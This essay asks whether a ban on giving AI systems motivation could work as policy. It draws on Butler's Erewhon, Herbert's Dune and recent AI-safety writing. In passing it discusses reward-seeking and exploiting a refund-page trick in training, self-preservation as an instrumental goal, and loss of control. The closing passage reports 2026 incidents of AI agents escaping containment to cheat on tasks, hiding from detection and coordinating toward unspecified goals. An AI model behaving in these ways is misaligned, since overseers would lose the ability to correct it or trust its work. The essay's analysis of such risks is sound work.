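# Whether a ban on giving machines motivation could work as AI policy

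## What would it mean to forbid giving machines motivation?

A proposed ban on machine motivation would let people build artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as they like but forbid them to give it goals or drives. It is narrower than the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind". Bans of both kinds are often called "Butlerian", after the Butlerian Jihad, a fictional revolt that ended with the destruction of every thinking machine, according to Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*.

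Unlike Herbert's commandment, which bans the machine itself, the narrower rule bans only giving a machine motivation, so what it prohibits depends entirely on what "motivation" means.

### A system that books travel

The makers of a travel-booking system might develop it in four stages. The first version, the lister, shows flights from London to Lisbon on a given day. The recommender puts one of them at the top and gives reasons. The buyer takes an instruction ("Lisbon by Friday evening, under £200"), picks a flight and pays for it. The rebooker keeps watching fares after the purchase. When it finds a cheaper seat, it cancels the old ticket and buys the new one without being asked, to keep costs low.

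The lister and the recommender are tool AI, which answers, predicts or recommends and leaves every action to a person. The buyer is goal-directed, meaning that we can predict its behaviour fairly well by assuming that it selects actions to bring about a particular outcome, which is its goal. Suppose the airline's website goes down and the buyer tries a travel agency, then a different airport. A list of steps no longer predicts what it will do next, but the assumption that it is trying to get the traveller to Lisbon by Friday does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point with a chess program, which reliably moves toward checkmate whatever the opponent does; nobody has to assume that it "wants" to win. A goal-directed system that can also act on the world, for example by paying for things, is an agent.

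Motivation, then, is whatever in a system makes it favour some outcomes over others. It could be a line of code, a sentence in the instructions or a tendency left by training, and a system can have it without having feelings. The recommender may have motivation too. If it ranks flights to bring about the sale with the highest commission, it is goal-directed even though it never makes the purchase itself.

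All four versions may use the same language model, a program that produces text. To turn that text into actions such as buying a ticket, developers write a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out its outputs. The model writes a search request, the scaffold runs the search and feeds the results back, and this continues until the model writes a purchase order and the scaffold sends the card details. Much of the difference between a harmless version that only lists tickets and one that keeps rebooking them can therefore lie outside the model, in the scaffold's loop and permissions.

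Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. People often confuse it with having goals. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and defines the top two levels by saying that the agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk needs approval, and that an observer can only monitor. The traveller is an approver if the buying agent stops before paying, and an observer if the rebooking agent changes the flight and the traveller learns of it from an email.

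These are working definitions, and the field has no agreed ones. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic calls them systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that always searches, takes the cheapest fare and pays, in that order, could fit OpenAI's definition but hardly Anthropic's. The rebooker is also hard to classify, because someone could write it as a ten-line script that cancels and rebooks if the fare drops below the price paid, and the traveller would see the same result. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) would not count that script as an agent, because the paper defines an agent as something that generates its course of action while running, and the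 script's course is fixed in advance.

### The harm that a ban is aimed at

Supporters worry about accidents in which a capable system effectively pursues an outcome that people do not want. The rebooker is a simple example. Told to keep costs low, it chooses a cheap route with two overnight connections, and the traveller notices and switches it off. People may be unable to switch off a far more capable system in charge of something larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

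The usual argument that a ban would fail is based on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. A system that rebooks trips to save money can't do so while switched off, so staying in operation helps it achieve its goal. A higher spending limit helps too. Both would also help if the goal were punctual arrival instead of cheap travel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both hold, intelligence alone will not give a machine decent aims, and a wide range of aims will lead to the same unwanted behaviour.

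The argument concerns what would be useful to a system that has goals, and is not evidence that a given system has them. A ban is attractive because the argument would not apply to a system without goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the danger to goal-directed behaviour combined with other powerful capabilities, and a ban would remove the goal-directed behaviour while keeping the other capabilities. Orthogonality does not show that this is possible, because it pairs levels of intelligence with different goals and leaves open whether a very capable system could have none. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, concludes that separating high capability from agency is possible in theory.

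### Where a model's tendencies come from

A ban would have to apply to some step in the making of these systems, and current models go through two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text written by people. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting model can continue a travel diary or an angry letter about a missed connection. People with goals wrote such texts, so predicting them well involves predicting how people pursue what they want. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues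 (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that a model may in this way pick up imitations of human drives, including self-preservation, that no designer specified.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a group of people comparing answers, or an automatic check on whether a program runs or a sum is correct. For the travel system, a developer might let the model attempt thousands of bookings on a copy of an airline's site and score each by price. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to low prices, whether that was comparing fares patiently or using a trick with the site's refund page. The developer wrote a scoring rule, and the weights end up with tendencies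 that did well under it. One possible result is reward-seeking, in which the system behaves so as to score well with whatever grades it, whether or not that serves the user. The model goes into a scaffold, with tools and a card number, only after these stages.

### Five things the ban could forbid

The mildest reading forbids **felt desires**: no machine may want anything in the way a person wants lunch. If present systems feel nothing, as is commonly thought, this would outlaw none of the four travel systems. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, though they add that it is very poorly understood. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in a lecture that robots will not take over because they don't care. The Conscious Entities post *meh bots* (2018) grants that no computer then had anything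 like human motives, but objects that a machine could do bad, out-of-control things without caring about anything. The rebooker, for example, can ruin a holiday without caring whether it does.

A much stricter reading forbids **any goal-directed behaviour**. It would ban the buyer, the rebooker, a recommender that ranks for commission, and the chess program. Chai and Railton break agency into seven capacities, from representing the surroundings to acting without outside control, and find enough of them in a robotic vacuum cleaner to give it some claim to being an agent. A legislature that adopted this reading would have to set a threshold or accept that the ban covers robotic vacuum cleaners.

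A narrower ban, probably closer to what most people picture, would cover **standing goals**, meaning goals that persist or that no user set. It would allow the buyer, because the traveller supplied its goal and the goal ends once the ticket is bought. It would forbid the rebooker, which has a goal with no end that perhaps no traveller asked for. Chai and Railton observe that humans still mostly set the goals of such systems, as a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, while the system works out sub-goals for itself. The law would have to say whether those sub-goals count, for example when a buyer opens a frequent-flyer account that nobody mentioned in order to get a lower fare. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes a related approach, in which regulators set ceilings on a system's agency, with lower limits in sensitive fields. The paper describes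 agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles.

The ban could also apply to how a system is trained rather than how it behaves, forbidding **training that rewards effects on the world**. Bengio and colleagues give the most exact version. They require that training depend only on a fixed body of data and the model's starting assumptions, with no feedback from what happens after anyone uses its predictions. This is the principle behind Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a system that estimates what is true and has no preference about what happens. In the travel example, a lister built on an ordinary chatbot would break the requirement, because developers trained that chatbot on human approval of its answers, which Bengio and colleagues count as rewarding downstream effects. But a rebooker could comply, provided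 that the model inside it only predicts fares and delays while a readable scaffold holds the instruction to save money. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument, which covers goals arising inside the predictor, does not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. They would have the predictor also serve as a guardrail that blocks an action if the predicted harm is too high.

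Last, the ban could forbid **acting without human approval**, whatever goes on inside the machine. The buyer would still be allowed if it asked before paying, and the rebooker would have to send a message and wait for approval. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over, but it opposes only systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A rebooker that only chooses among functions its developers wrote would be one level of autonomy below those systems, so it could be allowed under the paper's rule but banned under a rule requiring approval.

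| What the ban forbids | Lister | Recommender | Buyer | Rebooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt desires | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Any goal-directed behaviour | Legal | Illegal if it steers the traveller toward an outcome | Illegal | Illegal |
| Standing goals | Legal | Legal, unless it serves a goal no user set | Legal, if sub-goals do not count | Illegal |
| Training that rewards effects on the world | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
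| Acting without human approval | Legal | Legal | Legal if it asks before paying | Illegal |

### Five tests of a workable ban

Whichever of these a government chose, the rule would have to pass five tests to work as policy. One is definition, meaning that a builder should be able to tell beforehand whether a design is legal. This is difficult because a definition based on behaviour treats the ten-line script and the model-driven rebooker alike, while one based on mechanism separates them. Under the ban on reward for effects, somebody would have to decide whether marking a model's sums right or wrong rewards an effect on the world.

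Even if a rule is clear, inspectors may be unable to check whether a system complies. An inspector looking at the recommender may see the same flight at the top of the list whether the system favours the traveller or the commission. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness. Boddy and Joseph propose reading a model's internal activity instead of relying on its outputs, though they concede that their method still needs empirical validation.

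Enforcing a ban would require some way to make builders comply once a breach comes to light. This is hard with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model after release, and anyone can turn a legal lister into a rebooker by adding a little scaffold code. Incentives would also work against a regulator. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight will keep pushing systems toward autonomy, even if very capable AI does not strictly need autonomy.

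The fourth test is whether the ban would prevent the harm it targets, which even full compliance would not guarantee. Every builder could obey a ban on felt desires, and the accident that supporters fear could still happen. Human approval can also provide little supervision, as when a traveller taps "approve" on forty rebookings a week.

The remaining concern is that a machine that needs human approval may act too late. If an airline cancels the last flight of the evening at three in the morning, local time, a rebooker that can act alone takes the one remaining seat on the next plane, while the version that needs approval waits for someone who is asleep. The delay may even reduce safety. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car must make split-second decisions to avoid an accident, with no time to consult a human controller.

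## Who has proposed such a ban before, in fiction and in philosophy?

Samuel Butler and Frank Herbert, the two novelists behind the word "Butlerian", each imagined a society that outlaws machines, but neither singled out motivation. Butler's fictional lawmakers banned machines based on how long ago they were invented, while Herbert's banned machines that do the work of a mind. Outside fiction, writers who have argued for limits mostly worry about machines that feel or seem to feel, so a ban on goals themselves has little precedent.

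### Butler's machines

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman who ran a sheep farm in the province, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines.

Butler began by comparing the lever with the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Machines had advanced from one to the other very quickly, while animals and plants changed slowly. Darwin explained change in living things by natural selection, in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Butler proposed that machines are selected by their usefulness to people. People copy the machines that serve them, improve them a little and stop making the rest, which is how the bulky clocks of the thirteenth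 century led to the pocket watch. Nobody has to plan the outcome. Engineers keep adding parts that let a machine regulate itself because each such part is useful, and Butler expected self-regulation to become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race".

Butler predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would live comfortably, since the machines would still need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. The letter is an odd precedent for a ban on motivation because the ruling machines it describes have no ambition, jealousy or avarice, and enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". They would satisfy a ban on felt desires, yet they end up in charge because people have arranged their own lives around tending them. Butler thought anyone could already see this happening in 1863, as more and more men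 spent their working days minding engines.

Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines and wanted people to destroy every one, without exception. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, that would prove the machines had already won. This is a debater's trick, since no answer could count against him, but he had a serious point that a society can ban machines only while it can still live without them.

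Butler reworked the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country with almost no machinery. About five hundred years before his arrival, a treatise had persuaded the inhabitants to destroy their machines. The traveller translates it over three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*.

The treatise's author, whom Butler never names, admits that existing machines do no harm, but he fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He argues that consciousness arose on an earth that was once a hot ball with nothing conscious on it, so machines could become conscious even if they show little sign of it now. This establishes only that conscious machines are possible, but he thinks the possibility is reason enough to act, because people can still restrain the machines now and may be unable to later.

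The treatise uses a potato to answer the objection that an engine is merely mechanical and can't want anything. A potato left in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor, up the wall and out of the window toward the light, using any earth it meets on the way. It has no brain, yet it behaves as though it knew exactly what it wanted, and it "says these things by doing them, which is the best of languages". The treatise then poses a dilemma. If behaviour like the potato's involves some consciousness, engines may already have the beginnings of it. If it involves none, then people descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

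The potato is a fair example of goal-directed behaviour without a mind. Anyone who blocks one window and opens another can predict where the shoots will go by assuming that the plant is seeking light. Butler's author moves from purpose to awareness ("What is consciousness if this is not consciousness?"), and a lawmaker need not accept that step. But the potato is still a problem for a ban on any goal-directed behaviour. The author, who asks "Who can draw the line?", also mentions the governor, a device that lets in less steam when an engine runs too fast. An engine with a governor returns to one speed after every disturbance, much as the shoots return to the light, and it is hard to say why a rule against goal-directed machines should exempt it.

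Elsewhere in *Erewhon*, Butler takes a similarly broad principle to its conclusion. A prophet convinces the country that killing animals for food is wrong. Centuries later, a professor of botany argues that plants also look after their own interests with great intelligence, and so deserve the same respect. Many Erewhonians suspect him of secretly eating meat and wanting to make the original ban look absurd. By then, people have long been using exceptions to get around that ban. The prophet had permitted the meat of animals that died a natural death, and a judge ruled that being killed in self-defence counted as one. Shoppers could soon buy lamb with an inspector's certificate saying it had been killed in self-defence.

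The treatise also considers the objection that an engine has no will of its own, whereas its driver can stop whenever he pleases. The author replies that, barring accidents, the driver wants to stop only where his employers have told him to. He obeys because they supply his food and warmth, and the engine, too, stops if nobody feeds it. On this account, a motive is just whatever pushes a thing one way rather than another. The driver is conscious of his wants and the engine is not, but the author treats that difference as temporary.

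Those who expect machines to remain servants point out that people scrap any machine that stops serving them. The author answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that the human race would die out in six weeks if it lost all its tools, all its clothing and all knowledge of how to replace them. He therefore asks people to destroy only the machines they can spare, whereas Butler had demanded in The Press that they destroy them all.

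He also explains why nobody voluntarily stops improving machines. Machines cannot fight one another for survival as animals do, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind rivals who improve theirs. Competition among people drives this process, so it can continue without any machine wanting anything. The same competition would put anyone who obeyed a ban at a disadvantage to a neighbour who ignored it, and the treatise contains no answer to this problem.

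In the end its author appeals more to revulsion than to danger. He offers hardly any argument to those of his contemporaries who expect a pleasant life as the machines' domestic animals. He is horrified by the idea that anything could supersede his race, and he trusts that his readers will be too.

The only serious reply came from a writer who called man "a machinate mammal", an animal that keeps some of its limbs outside its body. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". On this view, a machine has no purposes of its own to forbid, since they all belong to the person using it. Butler had tried out the same idea in a newspaper piece in 1865, so he was partly arguing with himself. The comparison works well for a spade but less well for the travel system that rebooks flights while its owner sleeps, because a hand does not pick the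 destination or decide that a cheaper ticket is worth two overnight connections.

The first author won the argument, and the Erewhonians then had to decide which machines to destroy. He had asked for all the inventions of the past three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred. They settled on 271 years after several years of arguing over a kind of mangle, a machine with rollers for pressing laundry, which washerwomen used a great deal. The authorities ruled the mangle dangerous, and 271 years was just long enough to include it.

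Defining banned machines by age makes the rule easy to apply, because anyone who knows when an invention appeared can tell whether it is legal. A rule about consciousness or purpose lacks that advantage. But a machine's age has very little to do with how dangerous it is, and nobody in the novel explains how a mangle could threaten the human race. People argued about the mangle because some of them needed it and others feared it, and they chose the general rule afterwards to fit the result.

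The ban also led to a civil war that reportedly halved the population. During the war, the opponents of machinery used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more. After they won, they burned the engineering treatises and workshops. Three centuries later, feelings had cooled enough for scholars to collect fragments of old machines for museums. The traveller gets his copy of the treatise against machines from an antiquary, who is eager to meet him because the traveller once owned a watch.

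### What Herbert's commandment forbids

Herbert wrote much less about his own ban. *Dune* is set some ten thousand years later, and the novel's main explanation is a short glossary entry, reprinted in *Dune notes*, an annotated collection of passages from the series. The entry describes the Butlerian Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted 93 years and ended 108 years before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which came to control interstellar travel.

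Two characters in the novel differ over the wording of the commandment. Paul Atreides, the young hero, recites the familiar version, which forbids a machine in the likeness of a mind. Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam, a member of a secretive sisterhood who has come to test him, thinks scripture should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit a human mind". Both versions forbid machines that resemble a mind, regardless of what those machines want. Even a pocket calculator resembles a mind in a small way, and Herbert's empire appears to have none.

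Mohiam also gives Paul a reason for the revolt. People handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". These enslavers are human, and a machine with no goals beyond following its owner's instructions would serve their purpose.

In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Herbert returned to the subject through the emperor Leto II, Paul's son, who carries the memories of his ancestors. Leto explains that the rebels were fighting "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". In his view, people had used machines to make judgments they ought to have made themselves. He complains elsewhere that such devices increase the number of things people do without thinking. In one of his inherited memories, a preacher of the revolt tells a congregation, "Humans must set their own guidelines."

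Of the five possible meanings of a ban on motivation, a rule against acting without human approval comes closest to this. Leto would probably still object if a traveller tapped "approve" without thinking.

Other passages make it harder still to read Herbert's revolt as a war on disobedient machines. Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memory, at one point longs for a "compliant machine" to replace a human adviser, because one "could never distrust a machine". *Dune notes* reasonably argues that nobody who remembered a machine genocide would think this. Herbert's non-fiction is consistent with this. In *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a guide to home computers written with Max Barnard, he dismissed the idea of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence as good drama that would never happen. He blamed the way people use their tools and the beliefs they attach to them.

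Some evidence points the other way. Leto describes a plan by engineers on the planet Ix for a hunter-seeker, a flying weapon that would improve itself, seek out life and destroy it. A young woman named Siona has a vision of the last humans hiding in burrows as such machines approach. The weapon has a standing goal, so Herbert does come close to the danger that the narrower ban is meant to prevent. But he placed the weapon in a possible future, and no character says that anything like it caused the ancient revolt.

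After abolishing computers, the empire trains people to do their work. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, describes three schools of specialists. Mentats calculate and analyse, the Spacing Guild concentrates on the higher mathematics of navigation, and the Bene Gesserit, Mohiam's sisterhood, concentrate on politics and genetics. The training seems to work, since one Mentat tells his employer, Baron Harkonnen, that even the Baron could outperform the old computers. The empire also keeps an index of acceptable machines, whereas the Erewhonians used a cut-off year to decide which machines to allow. A list can follow danger more closely, but someone has to keep deciding what goes on it.

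The ban leads to a rigid society. DiTommaso argues that the revolt brought technology to a "specialized and codified halt" and deepened inequality, since rank determines who gets which training. The empire's social code is "a place for every man and every man in his place". The Guild's navigators need a drug from a single planet to steer between stars, and everyone else depends on the Guild. If Mohiam is right that people revolted against other people who owned the machines, the ban did not free them for long, because power passed to whoever controlled the trained specialists and the drug.

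The attitude that Leto blames survived the loss of the machines. Herbert describes one character whose gods are "Routine and Records" and who relies on Mentats and enormous filing systems. He professes respect for the Butlerian rules but plainly prefers statistics to individuals.

Ixian engineers profit from the ban by selling advanced devices that seem to comply with it while testing its limits. They work in secret, partly to hide the devices that break it. In the later novels they build machines "in the image of the mind", the kind that had started the revolt. Leto, who as emperor could stop them, travels in a cart they made. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), Ixian navigation machines compete with the Guild's human navigators. The taboo has lasted more than ten thousand years by then, and it fails as bans often do, because customers, including the authorities, want what the forbidden machines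 can do.

### The war in the prequels

Herbert died in 1986 without telling the story of the revolt. His son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson told it in three prequels, starting with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), and turned it into a war against machine rulers. In their version, a group of ambitious people who call themselves the Titans use humanity's dependence on thinking machines to seize power. They rule for a century, then give too much control to an AI program called Omnius, which overthrows them and enslaves nearly everyone for nine hundred years. A crusade lasting almost another century finally destroys it.

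The prequels' version is much closer to the modern fear of losing control, and it makes a better case for the narrow ban than anything Frank Herbert wrote. Omnius pursues its own ends, nobody can switch it off, and a law against machines with standing goals would have prevented it. *Dune notes* uses this point to argue against the prequels. If the enemy had been a murderous AI, a ban on autonomous AI would have been enough, and the revolt would have had no reason for its other slogan, "Man may not be replaced". This is a good argument as far as Frank Herbert's intentions go. In both versions, though, the trouble began when people willingly gave up their own judgment.

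### Arguments outside fiction

*The Lyceum Project: AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), by the historian of ancient Greece Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas, takes a view similar to that of the Erewhonian who thought of machines as spare limbs. Ober and Tasioulas start from Aristotle's view that people live well by exercising their own capacities for reason and for life in a community. A technology that reasoned and deliberated for them would take away part of what makes a life good, however well it did the job. They conclude that AI should be a tool that supports those capacities and does not replace them. Their argument most strongly supports a rule that keeps decisions with people, but it would also count against machines with standing goals of their own.

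The difficulty is that the word "tool" is so broad. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined tools that could do their work on command or by anticipating what was needed, such as shuttles that wove cloth by themselves. The system that rebooks flights unasked fits that description fairly well. It is a tool because it serves its owner, but it also acts alone toward a goal it pursues for months. If we call it a tool, we specify whose interests it should serve but not how it should behave. Butler's treatise adds the harder objection that people can become dependent on a machine even if it always remains a tool.

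Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defended a blunter version in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slave" Bryson meant a servant that people own and that is not a person. Bryson argued that because people design robots, they determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns. A robot would have needs that placed us under an obligation only if someone chose to build it that way. Nobody has to make that choice, and it would do harm, because people who treat machines as persons waste care that other people need and let manufacturers blame their products for accidents. Bryson concluded that we should not build machines to which we owe anything.

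Bryson assumes that robots will have goals, and she objects only to robots with a moral claim on us. Her position therefore supports a ban on felt desires but not on goals, along with a requirement that an owner or maker always answer for what the machine does. Under those rules, the rebooker would be legal, and whoever deployed it would pay for the ruined holiday.

In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen accepted that a robot could be a person but argued that it might still be permissible to build robots that truly want to do our chores, because serving us would then be good for them. A more damaging objection is to Bryson's first premise. Designers determine a robot's goals in that they set up its training, but they may not know what the training produced. If they can't tell which designs lead to feelings, a resolution never to build a machine with moral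 claims gives them little guidance.

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He proposed four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer: it is conscious, it has a model of itself as the one having the experience, some of its states have negative value for it (as when something frustrates its preferences), and it cannot recognise those states as products of its own modelling, so it experiences them as real. Because software is easy to copy, a single mistake could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Since nobody knows how likely this is, and the beings concerned could not consent, he concluded that we should not take the risk.

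Metzinger makes the clearest case for forbidding felt desires, though his moratorium also covers every other conscious experience, including pleasant ones. It doesn't cover unfelt goals, so a rebooking program with no inner life could keep seeking low fares indefinitely without breaking it. On Metzinger's analysis, designers could prevent suffering by removing any one of the four conditions.

The weak point is the phrase about knowingly risking consciousness, because researchers have no agreed theory of what produces consciousness. The moratorium might stop much of today's AI research under a permissive theory, but it would stop nothing that runs on a chip under a theory that ties consciousness to living tissue. Metzinger expected this and devoted half the paper to a programme for refining the ban as knowledge improves, and possibly lifting it early. But the moratorium may forbid some of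 the experiments that would improve that knowledge.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is more concerned with how AI appears to users. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he wrote that there was no evidence of consciousness in current systems, but that developers could soon build one that seemed conscious by combining existing techniques. His list of ingredients includes a long memory, a warm personality, claims to have experiences, apparent intrinsic motivation, goal-setting and autonomy. He suggested that training on more complicated rewards could give a system apparent desires of its own. He expected many users to then believe that the system could suffer and to campaign for its rights, which he thought would harm vulnerable people and divide society. He concluded that companies should leave out the signs of personhood.

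Suleyman comes closest to naming motivation as something to avoid, but he is concerned with the impression it makes. A company could comply by having its product speak flatly and deny wanting anything, without changing the scaffold or the training, so the rebooker would still cancel the same tickets. And if he is wrong about consciousness, a system trained never to mention its feelings would give nobody any reason to look for them.

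The neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel borrowed Herbert's phrase for his essay *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* (2021). Hoel thought that arguments about catastrophic risk were a poor foundation for a ban, because they invite endless dispute about probabilities. He used the example of human-animal hybrids. Most people who want to forbid them think that making one is wrong in itself, and don't first estimate the chance of an accident. Hoel wanted the same attitude toward machines that rival or exceed human minds. His ban fits none of the five readings. It would cover any sufficiently intelligent system, even one with no goals, so it is closer to the original commandment than to the narrower rule.

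Hoel's position is also close to that of Butler's treatise, which ends with an expression of horror, and both face the standard objection that disgust is a bad guide to law. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues this at length in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), on the grounds that people have felt disgust just as strongly about minorities and harmless private conduct. Hoel can answer that people sometimes feel revulsion at a real wrong before anyone can explain it, but a lawmaker would still need some other reason for deciding which revulsions to trust. Disgust at hybrids is also widespread, whereas more than a billion people now use AI, and a taboo is hard to keep up against something so many people find useful.

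The revolt has become a slogan, used well beyond the people who have a particular rule in mind. Popular Science reports that Mohiam's line about men with machines has been going around social media again. The magazine suggests that the revolt was a clever way for Herbert to keep AI out of his distant future so that he could write about power among people, and questions whether he meant it chiefly as a warning.

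## Do machines acquire goals that nobody gave them?

A ban on giving machines motivation rests on the assumption that builders add motivation and could leave it out. That is true of the ten-line script that rebooks flights, because its author typed the instruction to cancel when the fare drops. The makers of a trained model, however, choose the data and the scoring rules, and then have to find out what tendencies they have produced. If some of those tendencies amount to goals, a company could obey the ban in good faith and still build what the ban's supporters fear.

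### The case that intelligence comes without goals

People who think motivation is a separate part of a machine often start from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom pictures as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. On this view, even an extremely intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is equally useful for any goal.

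The orthogonality thesis draws some support from David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who learns that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know, including every truth about morality, and no particular motive would follow. But the thesis doesn't settle whether a machine could be intelligent and have no goal at all, because every point on Bostrom's graph combines a level of intelligence with some goal.

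In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that we expect intelligent things to want something because every intelligent thing we knew came from natural selection. He revised the essay two months later as *The Resource Frame*. Selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no more offspring, so all its abilities, including its intelligence, developed to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it does better at tasks, and nothing in that process depends on whether the model keeps itself in existence. Drexler therefore expects models to show "responsive agency", applying their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He compares them to cattle, which farmers bred for docility and milk, and he worries more about systems that harm people by pleasing them than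 about systems that fight to survive.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes an animal's drives, which persist in every context, from a program's narrow targets. He writes that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". This is true of the bare model, but not once a developer puts it in a scaffold that calls it every ten minutes, as the flight rebooker's scaffold does.

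The computer scientist Lance Fortnow takes a harder line in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand the result isn't evidence of desire. Several readers replied that brains may also compute, in which case following simple rules doesn't rule out having goals. Fortnow also allows that AI may seem to show goal-oriented behaviour, but he calls this "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". A regulator could agree with him and still worry, because the behaviour alone could cause the accident that a ban is meant to prevent.

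Drexler accepts, more readily than his original title suggests, that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He attributes this to imitation of people, reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over time, and companies maximising profit. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He needs only some designs that avoid these causes to show that capable AI need not be dangerous, but a law has to deal with whatever people actually build.

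### Wanting as part of competence

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that wanting can't be separated from the ability to do long and difficult tasks. He uses "wanting" to describe observable behavior, in which a system keeps heading for the same result whatever gets in its way.

Suppose a company asks a system to organise a conference that is a year away. If each week can bring any one of ten surprises, such as a strike or a speaker dropping out, a complete plan would have to cover 10<sup>52</sup> possible versions of the year. Nobody can write such a plan, so the system has to notice each surprise and find another way to the same result. If it can do that reliably for a year, it is behaving as though it wants the conference to happen. Soares concludes that early chatbots seemed to want very little for much the same reason that they were bad at long projects.

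The best objection is that this sort of wanting may be harmless. A model that proposes good ways around every obstacle to holding a conference will do the same for cancelling it if the user changes the prompt, so the user controls what the system "wants". Arguments about losing control depend on a goal that the user can't change, and Soares's definition doesn't require one. Critics also point out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop its opponent from tipping over the board.

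A related objection is that a developer could ask the model afresh each morning for the best next step, so the model would need no lasting goal. This works, but it moves the goal into the scaffold, which sends the model the same question every day and carries out the answer. From outside, the system would still appear to pursue the conference for a year. I think the objections succeed against the idea that competence makes a machine hard to control, but not against the more modest point that a system able to finish long tasks is goal-directed in some part.

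That would be a problem only for a ban on all goal-directed behaviour. Soares's second claim, that training a system toward one target can produce one that pursues a different target, matters more for the other readings. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of his book with Yudkowsky, predicts that a powerful AI would steer toward something that looks pointless and alien to us, even if its makers had asked for nothing foolish. The page argues largely from what happened with biological creatures, a comparison that Drexler has given reasons to distrust, so it is better to look at how training works.

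### Goals from imitation

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio tries to explain a series of incidents that year in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. He traces such behaviour to both main stages of training. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, like the potato in *Erewhon*.

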